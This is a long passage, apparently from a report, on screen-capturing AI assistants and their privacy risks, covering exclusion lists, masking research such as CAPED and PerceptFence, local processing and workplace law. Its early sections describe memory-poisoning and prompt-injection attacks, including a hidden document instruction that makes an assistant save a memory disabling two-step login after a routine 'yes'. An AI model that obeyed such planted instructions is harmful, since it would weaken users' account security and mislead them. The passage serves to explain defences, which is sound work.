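But labels can become unclear when a system combines memories. If GUM revises a proposition using both an advert and the user's message, the result has one trusted source and one untrusted source. Rejecting every such memory would discard much of what the assistant has learned. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) therefore measures how much of a memory's legitimate value survives an attack, and finds that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026)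 reports an attack that worked on six models and withstood defences at the input, model and system levels.

### Asking the user to confirm

OpenAI's agents ask for confirmation before some consequential steps, such as buying something or sending an email. This can stop a planted instruction even when every earlier defence has failed, if the user notices what is wrong. If the request reads only "Create the meeting?", the consultant will probably agree without seeing the extra address. The software should show her every recipient and what each will receive.

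Attackers can also exploit a user's routine agreement. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a document with a hidden instruction: if the user answers "yes" or "ok" to the assistant's next question, the assistant should save a memory that exempts them from two-step login. The user believes the question is harmless.

Asking users to confirm every new memory would be safer in principle, but a tool that summarises activity every few minutes would send dozens of requests a day, and most people would soon stop reading them. Automatic checks don't depend on the user's attention. In Anthropic's browser test, safeguards that scanned incoming content and used a classifier to block dangerous actions stopped every attack on Opus 5. A false memory could still pass both checks, because recommending the wrong supplier to the consultant doesn't look dangerous.

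## Who can keep material out of the record

If the software doesn't record a document or page, the assistant can't leak its contents or be misled by a malicious comment in it. But the person with the most to lose from a recording often has no say in it. The user controls most of the settings, and app developers can block screenshots of their own windows on some systems. People who write to the user usually can't exclude anything.

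### Pausing and excluding

The simplest control is to pause the recording. Computer History has a pause control in the Mac's menu bar, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT can now log your Mac activity in Europe*, so the consultant could pause before opening the takeover terms. This works only for material she can anticipate, which excludes notifications. She also has to remember to pause, or the terms go into the record, and to resume, or the assistant has no record of the rest of the afternoon.

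Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* explains how users can exclude apps and websites, which they have to do only once for each. Excluding a bank's web address also excludes the pages below it and related addresses, such as the bank's account site. But the app list shows only programs already on the PC, so users can't exclude one before installing it. Website filtering works in Edge, Firefox, Opera and Chrome. In other browsers built on Chrome's open-source code, Recall can skip private windows but not particular sites.

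A site on the exclusion list can still appear in snapshots, because Recall filters it only while its tab is in front. If the user excludes a clinic's website but leaves it open in a background tab, the clinic's name can appear in every snapshot of the browser. The name can also appear when the user opens the browsing history, and another site may display some of the excluded site's content, as when a news article includes a social media post.

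If users later notice that they didn't exclude an app or site, they can delete all its snapshots in one step. Recall also shows a small badge on its icon when a filter is active, so users can check an exclusion before they open anything private.

### Exclusion lists and permission lists

Users of Computer History can list either the apps and sites it must ignore or the only ones it may record.

Suppose the consultant has excluded her bank, her email and two messaging apps. On Tuesday, her client sends her a link to a data room, a website where the parties to a deal share confidential documents. She has never used this one, so it isn't on her list, and the software records it. If she had instead allowed only Word and Excel, the software would have ignored the data room, but the next day the assistant might not have been able to explain why she changed the price in her spreadsheet.

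An exclusion list protects only what the user thought of in advance. Soon after Microsoft announced Recall, Schneier's *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy* quoted a comment that called this design "default allow" and predicted that it would collect kinds of data nobody had stored before. New gaps also appear as people visit new sites. If someone visits ten new sites a week and one in twenty is sensitive, they will visit 26 sensitive sites in a year that aren't on the list.

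A permission list also fails when the user starts using a new app or site, but she is more likely to notice. The assistant gives a poor answer, and she can then add the data room. When an exclusion list fails, the assistant's answers may even improve, so nothing prompts her to check. Kaspersky recommends checking at least twice a week which apps and sites Computer History has tracked. That is sensible, but OpenAI's servers may have processed the events by then.

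Permission lists can also let in unwanted material. If an email program contains both a client's letters and the clinic's reminder, allowing the program allows both. A tool that photographs the whole screen can also capture a message from an unlisted app that pops up over a permitted window. Tools that use accessibility text can leave out such a message because they can trace each piece of text to its app.

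A permission list is still the better choice for anyone who handles other people's secrets. It works less well for people who mainly want help finding things they saw in unexpected places, because the list leaves those places out.

Context Vault, the app Microsoft was testing in October, is stricter still because the user chooses each item it saves. It would rarely store a secret by accident, but it can't supply context that the user didn't think to save.

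### Tests of Recall's filter

Nobody can list every place where a password might appear, so Recall also has a filter for sensitive information, which runs on the PC and is on by default. If the filter detects something like a card number or a password, Recall discards the whole snapshot instead of masking the sensitive part.

In December 2024, the journalist Avram Piltch tested the filter in a pre-release version of Recall. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* describes five situations:

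| What was on the screen | Did Recall save it? |
|---|---|
| A card number, username and password in Notepad, beside the words "Capital One Visa" | Yes |
| A loan application in PDF form, with a name, date of birth and Social Security number | Yes |
| A home-made web page asking for a card number, expiry date and security code | Yes |
| The payment page of the online shop Pimoroni | No |
| The payment page of the online shop Adafruit | No |

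Most of the details were invented, but Piltch also tried a real card of his own and got the same results. This check matters because the last digit of a real card number follows from the others by a fixed formula, so a filter could reasonably ignore an invented number that doesn't fit.

Five situations are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Piltch chose them to test the filter's limits. Still, he was right that they were realistic, since people do keep passwords in text files and fill in loan forms as PDFs. The filter worked on recognisable shopping pages but missed the same kind of number elsewhere, so it seems to have relied heavily on the surrounding page.

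Microsoft responded by pointing to its earlier promise to keep improving the filter and its request that users report anything it missed. The Register ran similar tests in August 2025, after Recall's release, and found that Recall still saved some passwords and card details. There doesn't seem to be a larger public test that counts misses across hundreds of ordinary screens, so users can't tell how much the filter has improved.

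### Windows that block screenshots

A developer can keep an app's content out of Recall for every user, including those who never open Recall's settings. On Windows, a program can mark its window so that it looks normal on the monitor but appears blank in screenshots. Video services use this marking as part of digital rights management (DRM), which prevents people from copying films.

In May 2025, the messaging app Signal began blocking Microsoft's Recall from capturing its chats, by default on Windows 11. Signal encrypts messages so that only the devices in a conversation can read them, but Recall could store messages shown on the screen without breaking that encryption. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (2025), on Signal's blog, jlund explained that Microsoft had given developers no specific way to keep their apps out of Recall. Recall already skipped private browser windows by default,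 and jlund argued that private messages deserved at least as much care.

The marking blocks every screenshot, including those the user wants, such as a picture of an address in a chat. More seriously, screen readers and magnifiers may stop working properly, so a user with poor sight may have to choose between reading messages comfortably and keeping them out of Recall. Signal lets users turn the protection off after confirming a warning, which restores access but also lets Recall capture the chats again. A blind user could prevent that by adding Signal to Recall's own exclusion list, which doesn't block other software from reading the window.

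### Phone assistants and the Mac

Signal extended its blocking to phones in November 2026, after Google and Apple had given their assistants, Gemini and Siri AI, ways to read the screen. These assistants pose much the same problem for app developers as Recall does, though they may not build up a timeline like Recall's. Signal's president, Whittaker (2026), warns in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that once an assistant has captured a chat, its contents can go to any local database or remote server the assistant uses. According to Starks (2026), in *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*, Signal's move also followed reports that Meta's AI agent, Muse, had been able to read Signal messages.

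The protection depends on the device:

| System | What Signal blocks | What else the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | All screenshots, by default | Exclude Signal in Recall's settings |
| iPhone with iOS 27 | All screenshots, by default | Exclude Signal from Siri AI, from iOS 27.2 on |
| Android | All screenshots, once Signal detects an assistant reading the screen | Turn the block on in advance, or turn off Gemini's screen reading for all apps |
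| Mac | Nothing | Exclude Signal from Siri AI on macOS 27, and separately from tools such as Computer History |

In *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, Pogorelec (2026) tried to take a screenshot of a chat, but the picture showed only Signal's logo on a white background.

Signal's rule on Android is more complicated because there are many versions of Android. On many phones, Signal can't detect attempted screenshots while it is blocking them, so it couldn't explain to users why an attempt had failed. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) reports that Signal therefore waits until it detects an assistant before blocking screenshots. If it fails to detect one, the chat stays exposed unless the user has turned on the block by hand.

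Whittaker calls blocking screenshots an "incomplete" remedy because an assistant might still read messages from files on the device. She also warns about agents such as Muse that use the accessibility permissions people grant during setup. Computer History relies on accessibility text, so blocking screenshots on the Mac probably wouldn't stop it.

Signal has no such block for the Mac because it has found no reliable way to build one. macOS can protect a window from continuous screen recording, but most agents take single screenshots. Apple's exclusion list covers Siri, search and suggestions but not other companies' assistants, so it isn't a full substitute. Someone who uses both Siri AI and Computer History has to exclude Signal from each separately.

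Signal wants operating system makers to let developers opt an app out of AI access to its screen, files and notifications without damaging its other functions. It also wants proper documentation, after spending months investigating what the assistants do with app data. *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google declined to comment and Apple did not immediately respond. Whittaker was a little more hopeful, writing that Google and Apple were discussing the problem with Signal.

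Apple had already added an option to exclude apps from Siri AI a month earlier, in iOS 27.2. Klosowski (2026) reported the change in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had campaigned for it. At the end of November, Google still had no such option for individual apps, and users could only turn off Gemini's automatic screen reading everywhere.

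Apple's setting leaves the choice to the user, whereas Signal wants developers to be able to opt their apps out too. But a company could use that opt-out to keep a rival's assistant away from its app, and people who want help with their own messages would lose it. Signal's current design avoids this by letting users turn the block off. A developer opt-out that users could override would protect the many people who never change a setting and still let others choose.

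### The other people in a conversation

Suppose a colleague sends the consultant a Signal message about the board's vote on the takeover and sets it to disappear after an hour. The consultant reads it on her Mac while Computer History is running. An hour later, the message is gone from both their devices, but the memory file may still record that the board votes on Thursday, and the colleague can't prevent this.

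The software kept the contents of the disappearing message even though both the sender and the consultant were happy for it to disappear. Recipients have always been able to keep such a message by photographing the screen, but here the consultant never decided to keep it.

In a group, a single member's device is enough. If each member's device has a chance *p* of recording the chat, and the devices are independent, then for *n* other members

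chance that at least one device records it = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5%, the chance is 37% for nine other members and 62% for nineteen. The 5% is only an illustration, and people in the same workplace are likely to use the same tools, so their devices aren't independent. But one careful member can't protect a large group. Signal's default settings help because they protect messages on the devices of people who have never thought about the problem.

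OpenAI leaves it to the user to protect other people. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI tells users to turn Computer History off while communicating with others unless they have "prior express consent". The consultant can ask for consent before a scheduled call but not before an unexpected message arrives, so the practical way to follow the instruction is to exclude her email and chat apps altogether.

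Laws on recording conversations offer only partial protection. US federal law generally lets one participant record a call without telling the others, while California and several other states require everyone's consent to record confidential calls. These rules deal mainly with live conversations, so they may not apply to a screenshot of a message the user has already received. It's less clear how they would apply to a summary made from a call's live captions.

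Data-protection law in the EU and the UK covers written messages too. It exempts purely personal or household activity, so it would rarely affect someone who records a chat with a friend for their own use. The exemption wouldn't cover the consultant, because she records her clients and colleagues as part of her job. Whoever is responsible for the recording, most likely her firm, needs a lawful basis for it.

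### Screen capture at work

Employers have their own reasons to limit these tools. Kaspersky's *How to prepare corporate cybersecurity for all-seeing AI assistants*, written in mid-2024, points out that a capture can keep a copy of data the company was supposed to delete, or save the text of an encrypted email without the encryption. Another comment that Schneier quoted describes how opposing lawyers in a lawsuit could demand the Recall data and insist that the company leave the feature on. The company might then have to hand over screenshots of old emails it had deleted.

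Kaspersky recommends that companies ban such assistants by default and grant exceptions for jobs that would benefit substantially. A company would first try the tool with a few employees and compare their work with that of a control group. This advice predates Recall's redesign, but such a trial would also add to the scarce evidence on whether these assistants are useful. The policy should cover personal computers that employees use for work, because company documents can be captured there too.

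A company may also want the record so it can check on its staff. On 19 December 2024, the French data-protection authority, CNIL, fined a real-estate company €40,000 for monitoring its employees excessively. The company's software measured periods without keyboard or mouse activity and took regular screenshots of employees' computers. CNIL objected that the screenshots could capture private material such as personal emails, chat messages and passwords.

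The case doesn't settle whether an employer may use periodic capture to give an assistant context. The company was measuring its employees' performance, and the fine also covered continuous filming of staff with sound. An employer whose assistant keeps each record private to the employee would have a stronger argument. But the captures would contain the same emails and passwords, and the employer would have to explain why something less intrusive, such as a permission list limited to a few work apps, wouldn't be enough.

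Computer History's individual opt-in protects employees only if they can refuse without consequences. European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to something their employer wants, since refusing may harm their prospects.

In May 2024, just after Microsoft announced Recall, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said it was asking the company about the safeguards for users' privacy. It had not found that Microsoft had broken the law. Fortune (2024) cited the lawyer Daniel Tozer, who said that Microsoft would need a lawful basis to record and redisplay users' personal information. Microsoft says it receives no snapshots, which weakens that argument against Microsoft. The argument still applies to a company that runs Recall on its employees' PCs, because that company decides why and how to record them.

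### Availability in Europe

OpenAI never offered Chronicle in the EU, the UK or Switzerland, but it made Computer History available there on 20 August 2026.

In autumn 2026, an employer in Paris can therefore offer staff a tool that had no counterpart from OpenAI in France that spring. Not every use of it at work is necessarily lawful. Computer History can record the text of personal emails and chats like those that concerned CNIL, so the employer still has to justify collecting that text.

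## Masking captures before upload and processing them locally

Exclusion works on whole apps and websites, so it can't separate a client's letters from the clinic's reminder in the consultant's email program. Masking could cover the reminder and leave the letters visible. The masking has to happen on hardware she controls, because otherwise the provider receives the reminder before masking it.

Most research on masking concerns agents that operate a phone. Their screenshots can incidentally expose private information, just as background captures can. But these agents have an instruction from the user, and most of the methods rely on it to decide what to cover.

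### How CAPED masks a screen

CAPED, which Shen and colleagues described in June 2026, sits between a phone and the remote model that operates it. For example, a user might ask the model to send Bob a message in WhatsApp.

A small local language model first reduces the request to three fields: the app (WhatsApp), the subject (Bob) and the type of subject (a person). CAPED also replaces Bob's name with a placeholder, so the remote model can refer to him without receiving his name. This step has to run locally too, because a request can contain information as private as what is on the screen.

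CAPED then finds the separate elements in each screenshot, using OCR for text and a detector for icons and images. The default protection depends on the app in use. Settings pages stay fully visible. In a photo gallery, CAPED covers images but leaves text visible, and in a messaging app or health dashboard it covers both.

Next, CAPED uncovers what the task needs. It shows text that contains the subject's name or is close to the subject in meaning. For images, a vision-language model checks whether each crop shows the subject or is a button the agent needs. The chat with Bob becomes visible, while previews of other people's messages stay covered.

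Finally, CAPED draws solid blocks over the images it is hiding, replaces names in the remaining text with placeholders, and releases the picture. If the agent tries to tap a covered area, CAPED can ask the user to reveal it for that one action. Shen and colleagues didn't test this feature with real users. Their logs contain only three such requests, and the software approved all three automatically.

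### What CAPED still lets through

The privacy test used the 28 phone tasks with planted private details. Shen and colleagues scored each completed task by what a model could still find in the released screenshots:

leakage = total weight of the details found / total weight of the details planted

Details the task required don't count toward leakage. Health, financial and legal details have a weight of 3, private messages 2, and names or shopping preferences 1. If the screens contain a diagnosis, a private message and a shopping preference, and the model finds only the message, the leakage is 2/6, or 0.33.

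| Version | Leakage | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.766 | 24 of 28 |
| CAPED | 0.268 | 25 of 28 |
| CAPED without checks on individual elements | 0.124 | 21 of 28 |
| CAPED without the fields describing the task | 0.028 | 9 of 28 |

CAPED removed about two thirds of the leakage without making the agent less successful. The average task score, which gives credit for partial success, was 0.929 with CAPED and 0.893 without it, but Shen and colleagues rightly don't read this as an improvement. In the last row, which matters most for passive capture, CAPED had no description of the task and covered so much that the agent failed at most tasks, often before it reached the private screens.

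The average also depends heavily on the apps. CAPED reduced leakage from 1.000 to 0.217 in three mock apps built for the test, but only from 0.433 to 0.347, or by about a fifth, in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos. The test included only nine tasks in those real services, but their crowded lists of messages and files look more like an ordinary working screen than the mock apps do.

On AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks, the agent completed 77 without protection (66.4%) and 64 with CAPED (55.2%). With CAPED, it failed 19 tasks that it had completed without protection and completed six that it had failed. Shen and colleagues attribute seven of the 19 failures to CAPED itself, and the rest to software faults or problems that went away in a rerun. They didn't measure leakage on AndroidWorld.

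Careful masking may also cause a larger loss than the one measured on AndroidWorld. CAPED leaves everything visible in apps it doesn't recognise, which accounted for 44.9% of the recorded steps. Covering unfamiliar apps by default would be safer, but the agent would probably fail more often.

### Masking by planned action

Cen and colleagues tested a filter of the same kind and measured how much of a user's profile a model could still infer afterwards. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B divides each screenshot into elements and classifies each one by whether it is private and whether it is relevant to the agent's planned actions. The software then pixelates the private elements that are irrelevant to those actions.

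The paper's abstract reports that the filter cuts profiling by up to 58% while reducing performance by only about 8%, but these two figures come from different versions of the filter. The table gives the range across the models tested, with each change relative to the result without masking.

| What the software covers | Fall in profile attributes inferred | Fall in correct actions by the agent |
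|---|---|---|
| Private regions, without separating the elements | 17–26% | 27–34% |
| Every private element | 35–58% | 15–20% |
| Private elements that the task doesn't need | 31–47% | 6–10% |

The 58% figure is for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the weakest of the five models, when the filter covered every private element. With the relevance check, which keeps the loss at about 8%, the reduction was about a third for most models.

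GPT-5-mini still got 47.2% of the profile right after this filtering, more than Qwen2.5-VL 7B did with no masking (40.1%). The protection a filter gives therefore depends on which model receives the picture, and that model may improve after the user has sent the picture.

Masking also seems to reassure people more than it protects them. The study's 16 participants each viewed one masked and one unmasked session. They rated 13 of the unmasked sessions as high risk and only five of the masked ones. But people can't easily judge what a model might infer from the elements left unmasked.

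### Covering private text or replacing it

Wang and colleagues compared black boxes, mosaics, random blocks and replacement text as ways of hiding private content. Seven models each planned their next step from the original screenshots and from the protected ones, and GPT-5 scored from 0 to 4 how closely the two plans agreed.

Replacement had the lowest average score, 1.79, even though a contact page with an invented phone number still looks like a contact page. Black boxes averaged 1.97, mosaics 2.06 and random blocks 2.11. Replacement may have scored lowest because a model treats a substitute as real, whereas it can recognise a black box as missing information. Random blocks scored highest partly because they hid less.

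The ranking of masking methods varies between tests. When models had to find the right place to tap on an Android screen, four of five did slightly better with replacement text than with black boxes. Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the right place 97.9% of the time on the original screens, 78.6% with replacement text and 77.5% with black boxes. Neither test measured whether an agent could finish the whole task.

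Invented values can also introduce errors into an assistant's memory. If the software replaces the name of the consultant's client with another company's, the memory file will link her to the wrong company, and the assistant will repeat the mistake in later answers. A consistent placeholder like CAPED's is safer. The computer could keep a private table linking each placeholder to the real name and restore the names after the summary returns.

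### Allowing, masking or asking

A fixed rule can't settle every screen, because the same bank balance may be necessary in one task and private in the next. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to allow a screenshot, mask part of it, or ask the user. It makes this decision on a computer that the user or their organisation controls.

MaskClaw extracts the text and other evidence from the screen, then searches a local store of rules. Each rule specifies where it applies, what triggers it and what to do. For example, a rule might require masking a patient's diagnosis when the recipient is outside the clinic. A specific rule overrides a general one. If no rule fits well enough, MaskClaw bases its decision on whether the task needs the information, how far to trust the recipient and how sensitive the content is.

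Zhao and colleagues tested MaskClaw on 832 reconstructed screens for three invented users: one in healthcare, one selling goods by livestream and one in an office. MaskClaw made the right choice on 71.7% of the screens, compared with 55.7% for a matcher that looks for patterns such as card numbers and 53.3% for a local vision-language model without the stored rules. Masking was the right choice for 438 screens, so always masking would have scored 52.6%, almost the same as the local model without the rules.

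MaskClaw failed to choose masking for 19.6% of the screens that needed it, though in some of these cases it asked the user instead, which needn't expose anything. Private text may also stay readable after masking. In a separate check of the masked pictures, 73.3% showed no sign of this.

The local model was worst at identifying when to ask the user, detecting only 37.7% of the screens where the user should decide. Cloud models asked too often. Given all the context except the stored rules, one asked about nearly everything and made the right choice only 16.6% of the time. It also had to receive the unmasked screen before it could ask.

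Asking the user is even less practical for background capture. In the benchmark, 9.6% of screens required a question. If the same share applied to a working day, a five-minute timer would produce about nine questions and a five-second timer over 550. The software could ask once per app or document and remember the answer, but that would amount to building the user's exclusion list for them.

MaskClaw tries to learn from corrections by drafting a new rule when a user cancels an action or edits a result, then testing the rule in a simulated task before saving it. Many drafts were well worded but failed in simulation. Among rules about money transfers, 52.4% passed a strict check of their wording, but only 12.2% passed the simulation.

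### Rules based on the type of content

*PerceptFence* describes a simpler approach that needs no instruction. Its rules depend on the type of content, so it treats an API key as private whatever the user is doing. It has separate controls for what the model receives, what is stored in memory and what the assistant may say. If a shared screen shows a support ticket number and an API key, the software passes on the ticket number, replaces the key with a marker and blocks any memory or answer containing the key.

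The main test used 480 synthetic screens from software development, such as command-line windows and customer records. The test software rendered them in Chrome, lowered the quality of some to imitate screen sharing, and read them with OCR. Of 1,560 planted secrets and personal details, 968 were still recoverable after OCR. PerceptFence removed 889 of these (91.8%). Microsoft's Presidio, a general tool for finding personal data, removed 58.1%.

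PerceptFence did even better on three types of screen that its developers had not used while writing the rules, removing 97.4%, but it kept only 76.3% of the text needed for the task. The filter treated the label of a stored secret as the secret itself and removed it all 50 times. It also treated a server address as an email address and removed it all 45 times, so a programmer asking for help with that server would get a poor answer.

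Fixed patterns can also fail when text departs from the expected form. OCR sometimes turned the hyphens around a private key into longer dashes, so the filter missed the key. PerceptFence removed only 49.2% of people's names, which have no standard form, while Presidio removed 73.3%. A diagnosis or a planned takeover is at least as hard to describe with a pattern as a name is.

A vision-language model might still read the 592 details in the image that OCR couldn't recover. PerceptFence avoids that problem only if the assistant receives the filtered text and no image. Its developers have not built the live capture component, so nobody has tested it on a real working day.

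### GUM's filter for social norms

GUM, the research system that stores propositions about the user, and its privacy filter are both built for passive capture. The filter applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss test results with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

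Suppose a professor types a banking password. GUM first retrieves what it has stored about the professor's habits, for example that they are careful with login details and discuss money only with their spouse. Llama then answers five questions: whether the user is disclosing something new, what kind of information it is, who it is about, who will receive it, and whether the model should receive it at all. Here the last answer is no, so the filter discards the whole update.

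Participants in the email study flagged 7 of the 180 propositions that had passed this filter, and two people flagged five of the seven. One of the two complained about the proposition based on a phishing email, which was as much a problem of accuracy as of privacy. The study had no version of GUM without the filter, so we can't tell how much the filter contributed to the low number of complaints.

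The filter also runs too late to protect the capture itself, because a vision-language model has already turned the screenshot into text by the time Llama processes it. If that first model ran on a provider's server, the provider would already have the password, and the filter would only keep it out of the profile.

The filter also needs a private profile of the user to recognise what is private. It can take into account that the professor discusses money only with a spouse because GUM has stored that fact, but a new user has no such history. Even a well-known norm may not be enough, because people have clear expectations about who should read a clinic's letter but few about whether an assistant should remember it.

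### Masking without an instruction

The relevance checks need a task to judge what is relevant, and passive capture doesn't provide one. CAPED's results suggest that treating background recording as a very broad task, such as "remember whatever may be useful," would increase leakage. Even for narrower open-ended requests in its test, such as finding a recent photo, CAPED had to leave much more of the app visible. Leakage in successful runs was 0.614 for those requests, compared with 0.191 for the others.

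The software could instead guess the task from the screen. If it concluded that the consultant was editing the takeover terms, it could cover everything else. But the best model in the GUIDE study recognised a person's state of work less than half the time. A wrong guess could cover the draft and leave the clinic's reminder visible. Even if the guess were correct, the software might cover a message about another project, and she might ask about that message the next morning.

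Passive capture has an advantage over an agent because it doesn't need to press any buttons. Many of the losses in these tests came from agents choosing a wrong action after masking changed the screen. A summariser could work with a heavily masked screenshot as long as the main document stayed readable. For someone who only wants help with reports, software could cover every image, notification and sidebar without losing much useful information.

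But a summariser can't recover from a bad mask as easily as an agent can. An agent that can't find Bob's chat can ask the user to uncover it while the app is still open, whereas if background software covers the March figure, nobody may notice until the original capture is gone.

A standing instruction might be the best substitute for a task. The consultant could name the two projects she wants help with, and the software would mask everything unrelated to them. Because she would be permitting topics instead of apps, the software could leave a client's email visible while masking the clinic's reminder in the same inbox. A local model would still have to classify each element by topic, which none of these studies tested.

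### How small miss rates add up

A filter that misses few details per capture can still miss something most days. Suppose that a computer sends captures to a provider all day, that *n* of them each contain one private detail, and that the filter misses each detail with probability *m*. If the misses are independent, the formula is the same as for the members of a group chat:

chance that at least one detail gets through = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

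PerceptFence missed 8.2% of the private details in its test. A five-minute timer takes 96 captures in an eight-hour working day, and about one in ten might contain something private. If ten captures (*n* = 10) each contain one private detail and the misses are independent, the chance that the filter misses at least one is 57%. The table also includes a much better filter that misses only 1% of details.

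| Captures with a private detail | Filter that misses 8.2% | Filter that misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1% |
| 10 | 57% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |

The share of private captures is invented for the example, and the 8.2% comes from synthetic screens. The most doubtful assumption is that the filter's misses are independent from one capture to the next. If a bank page stays open and unchanged for ten minutes, a filter that catches the account number once will probably catch it every time, so the tenth capture adds little risk. A filter that can't recognise the number will miss it every time.

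Small changes, such as scrolling or resizing the window, weaken this link. OCR may read the same number differently afterward, and the filter may then miss a number it masked before. A single miss is enough to expose a password or an account number. Dropping near-identical frames before masking therefore helps privacy a little, because it leaves fewer images in which the filter can fail.

A provider that keeps the masked captures can also combine the information left in them. CAPED assesses each screenshot separately, without tracking what earlier ones revealed, so it could miss a pattern like the hospital car park and the blocked Thursdays.

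### Running the model on the user's computer

All of these filters need local computing power, and the better ones need a lot. The filter that Cen and colleagues tested took 19.7 seconds per screenshot on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card. At that speed, 96 captures would take about half an hour, and the 5,760 captures from a five-second timer would take over 31 hours. CAPED added about 2.3 seconds per step, which would come to about 3.7 hours for 5,760 captures, but Shen and colleagues ran it on separate test computers, not on a phone.

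If a computer can spend that long identifying what to mask, it may be simpler to generate the summary there as well. The captures would then never have to leave the machine, so they wouldn't need to be masked for the provider.

Memory limits which models can do this. A rough estimate is

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes each needs about 16 GB, close to the 17 GB that Cen and colleagues measured. Storing each parameter in one byte reduces this to about 8 GB, usually with some loss of quality. The Llama model in GUM has 70 billion parameters, or 140 GB at two bytes each. GUM's designers chose openly available models so that people could eventually run GUM themselves, but for their studies the designers ran the models on their own servers.

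Coco, the desktop assistant that adapts to its user, is closer to something a person could run at home. It achieved its best benchmark result with a 9-billion-parameter model, and Shao and colleagues measured its speed on a small Nvidia computer and a consumer graphics card. Their half-hour replay included 80 requests, which left an average of about 22 seconds to process each one.

An assistant that only writes memories has more time to process captures than one that offers help as the user works. It could save them and process them at lunch or overnight, when the computer is idle, but they would then stay on the disk longer, where malware could copy them. A slower computer would therefore have to either take fewer captures or keep the raw ones for longer.

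### What a smaller model loses

The clearest comparison of screen reading comes from privacy tests by Cen and colleagues. GPT-5-mini found nearly twice as many of the planted private details as the small Qwen2.5-VL 7B, though a current small model may do much better. Summarising work is a different task from finding private details, but both require a model to read and understand a cluttered screen.

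Training can make up for a model's small size on a narrow task. In ProAgentBench, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on real behaviour more accurately predicted when people would turn to AI than any model that received only a prompt. Nobody seems to have published a test in which the same people used one screen-memory assistant with a local model and then with a cloud model, so the loss in everyday usefulness from running the model locally is unknown.

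The gap between local and cloud models is a more serious problem for masking than for local processing. A weaker model mainly lowers the quality of the output in local processing, but in masking it also reduces privacy. The filter has to run before upload, so it usually depends on a small model, while a much stronger one may examine the result. The small model must recognise every clue that the stronger model could use. This probably explains part of what GPT-5-mini could still infer after the Qwen filter had masked the captures.

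### Confidential computing

Someone whose computer is too slow to run the model could send captures to a remote server that uses confidential computing, which prevents the server's operator from reading them. This is the same idea as the enclave in Recall. The server's processor isolates and encrypts a region of memory, and the model runs inside it. The user's computer first requests a signed statement of which software is running there, and sends the capture only if the statement matches a trusted version.

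Processing captures in a secure enclave on the provider's server could protect them from the provider's staff and from malware elsewhere on the server, while still letting the user use a large model. *PerceptFence* cites Slalom, an early research system that ran neural networks with the help of such an enclave, and notes that companies now apply the idea to cloud assistants.

The user still has to trust the maker of the processor and the software inside the protected region. If that software writes the summary to an ordinary log, the encryption no longer protects it. Outsiders therefore need to be able to inspect the code, and the signed statement has to show that the server is running that code and nothing else. Recall's enclave had a similar weak point in the program that received data from the enclave.

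### What remains when nothing leaves the machine

When captures are processed locally, the provider has no copy to retain or to hand over under a court order. Local processing doesn't protect against an infostealer or a partner who knows the password, and it may leave more for them to find because the user has less reason to exclude anything. It also doesn't stop an employer from examining a company laptop.

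A malicious comment on a web page can also mislead a local model, and small models may be easier to fool than the best commercial ones. A colleague who sends a disappearing message hasn't agreed to have it recorded, even if the model runs locally.

Even when a tool promises that nothing leaves the machine, data also tends to leave when the user asks for help. The tool can write its summaries locally and then add them to a prompt for Claude or ChatGPT. The provider then receives the sentence about the planned takeover, the most important information in the consultant's draft, even though it doesn't receive the draft itself.

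Even a small request to an outside service can reveal private context. Gumbo, the assistant built on GUM, searched files locally but called Google's Gemini to search the web. A search for cheap suit rentals in Chicago suggests the user's destination, the reason for the trip and a tight budget. Such outside tools were off by default, and users could turn on the ones they wanted.

When the consultant types "help me plan the staffing section", however, the software now has an instruction and can check each memory against it, much as CAPED checks each element on a screen. It can send the summary of the draft and leave out the memories about the clinic and the takeover. It can also replace names with placeholders before sending, and restore them in the answer.

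Filtering at this stage is easier than masking every capture because the memories are already text, each request uses only a few of them, and the user can read them before they are sent. In iPrefBench, one agent did as well with 50 relevant events as with a full history, which suggests that filtering needn't make the answer much worse. The method fails when the request is about the secret itself. If the consultant asks for help with the takeover, the model needs the terms, so they can't be filtered out. She then has to choose between a local model that may do the job less well and a provider that her client has agreed to.
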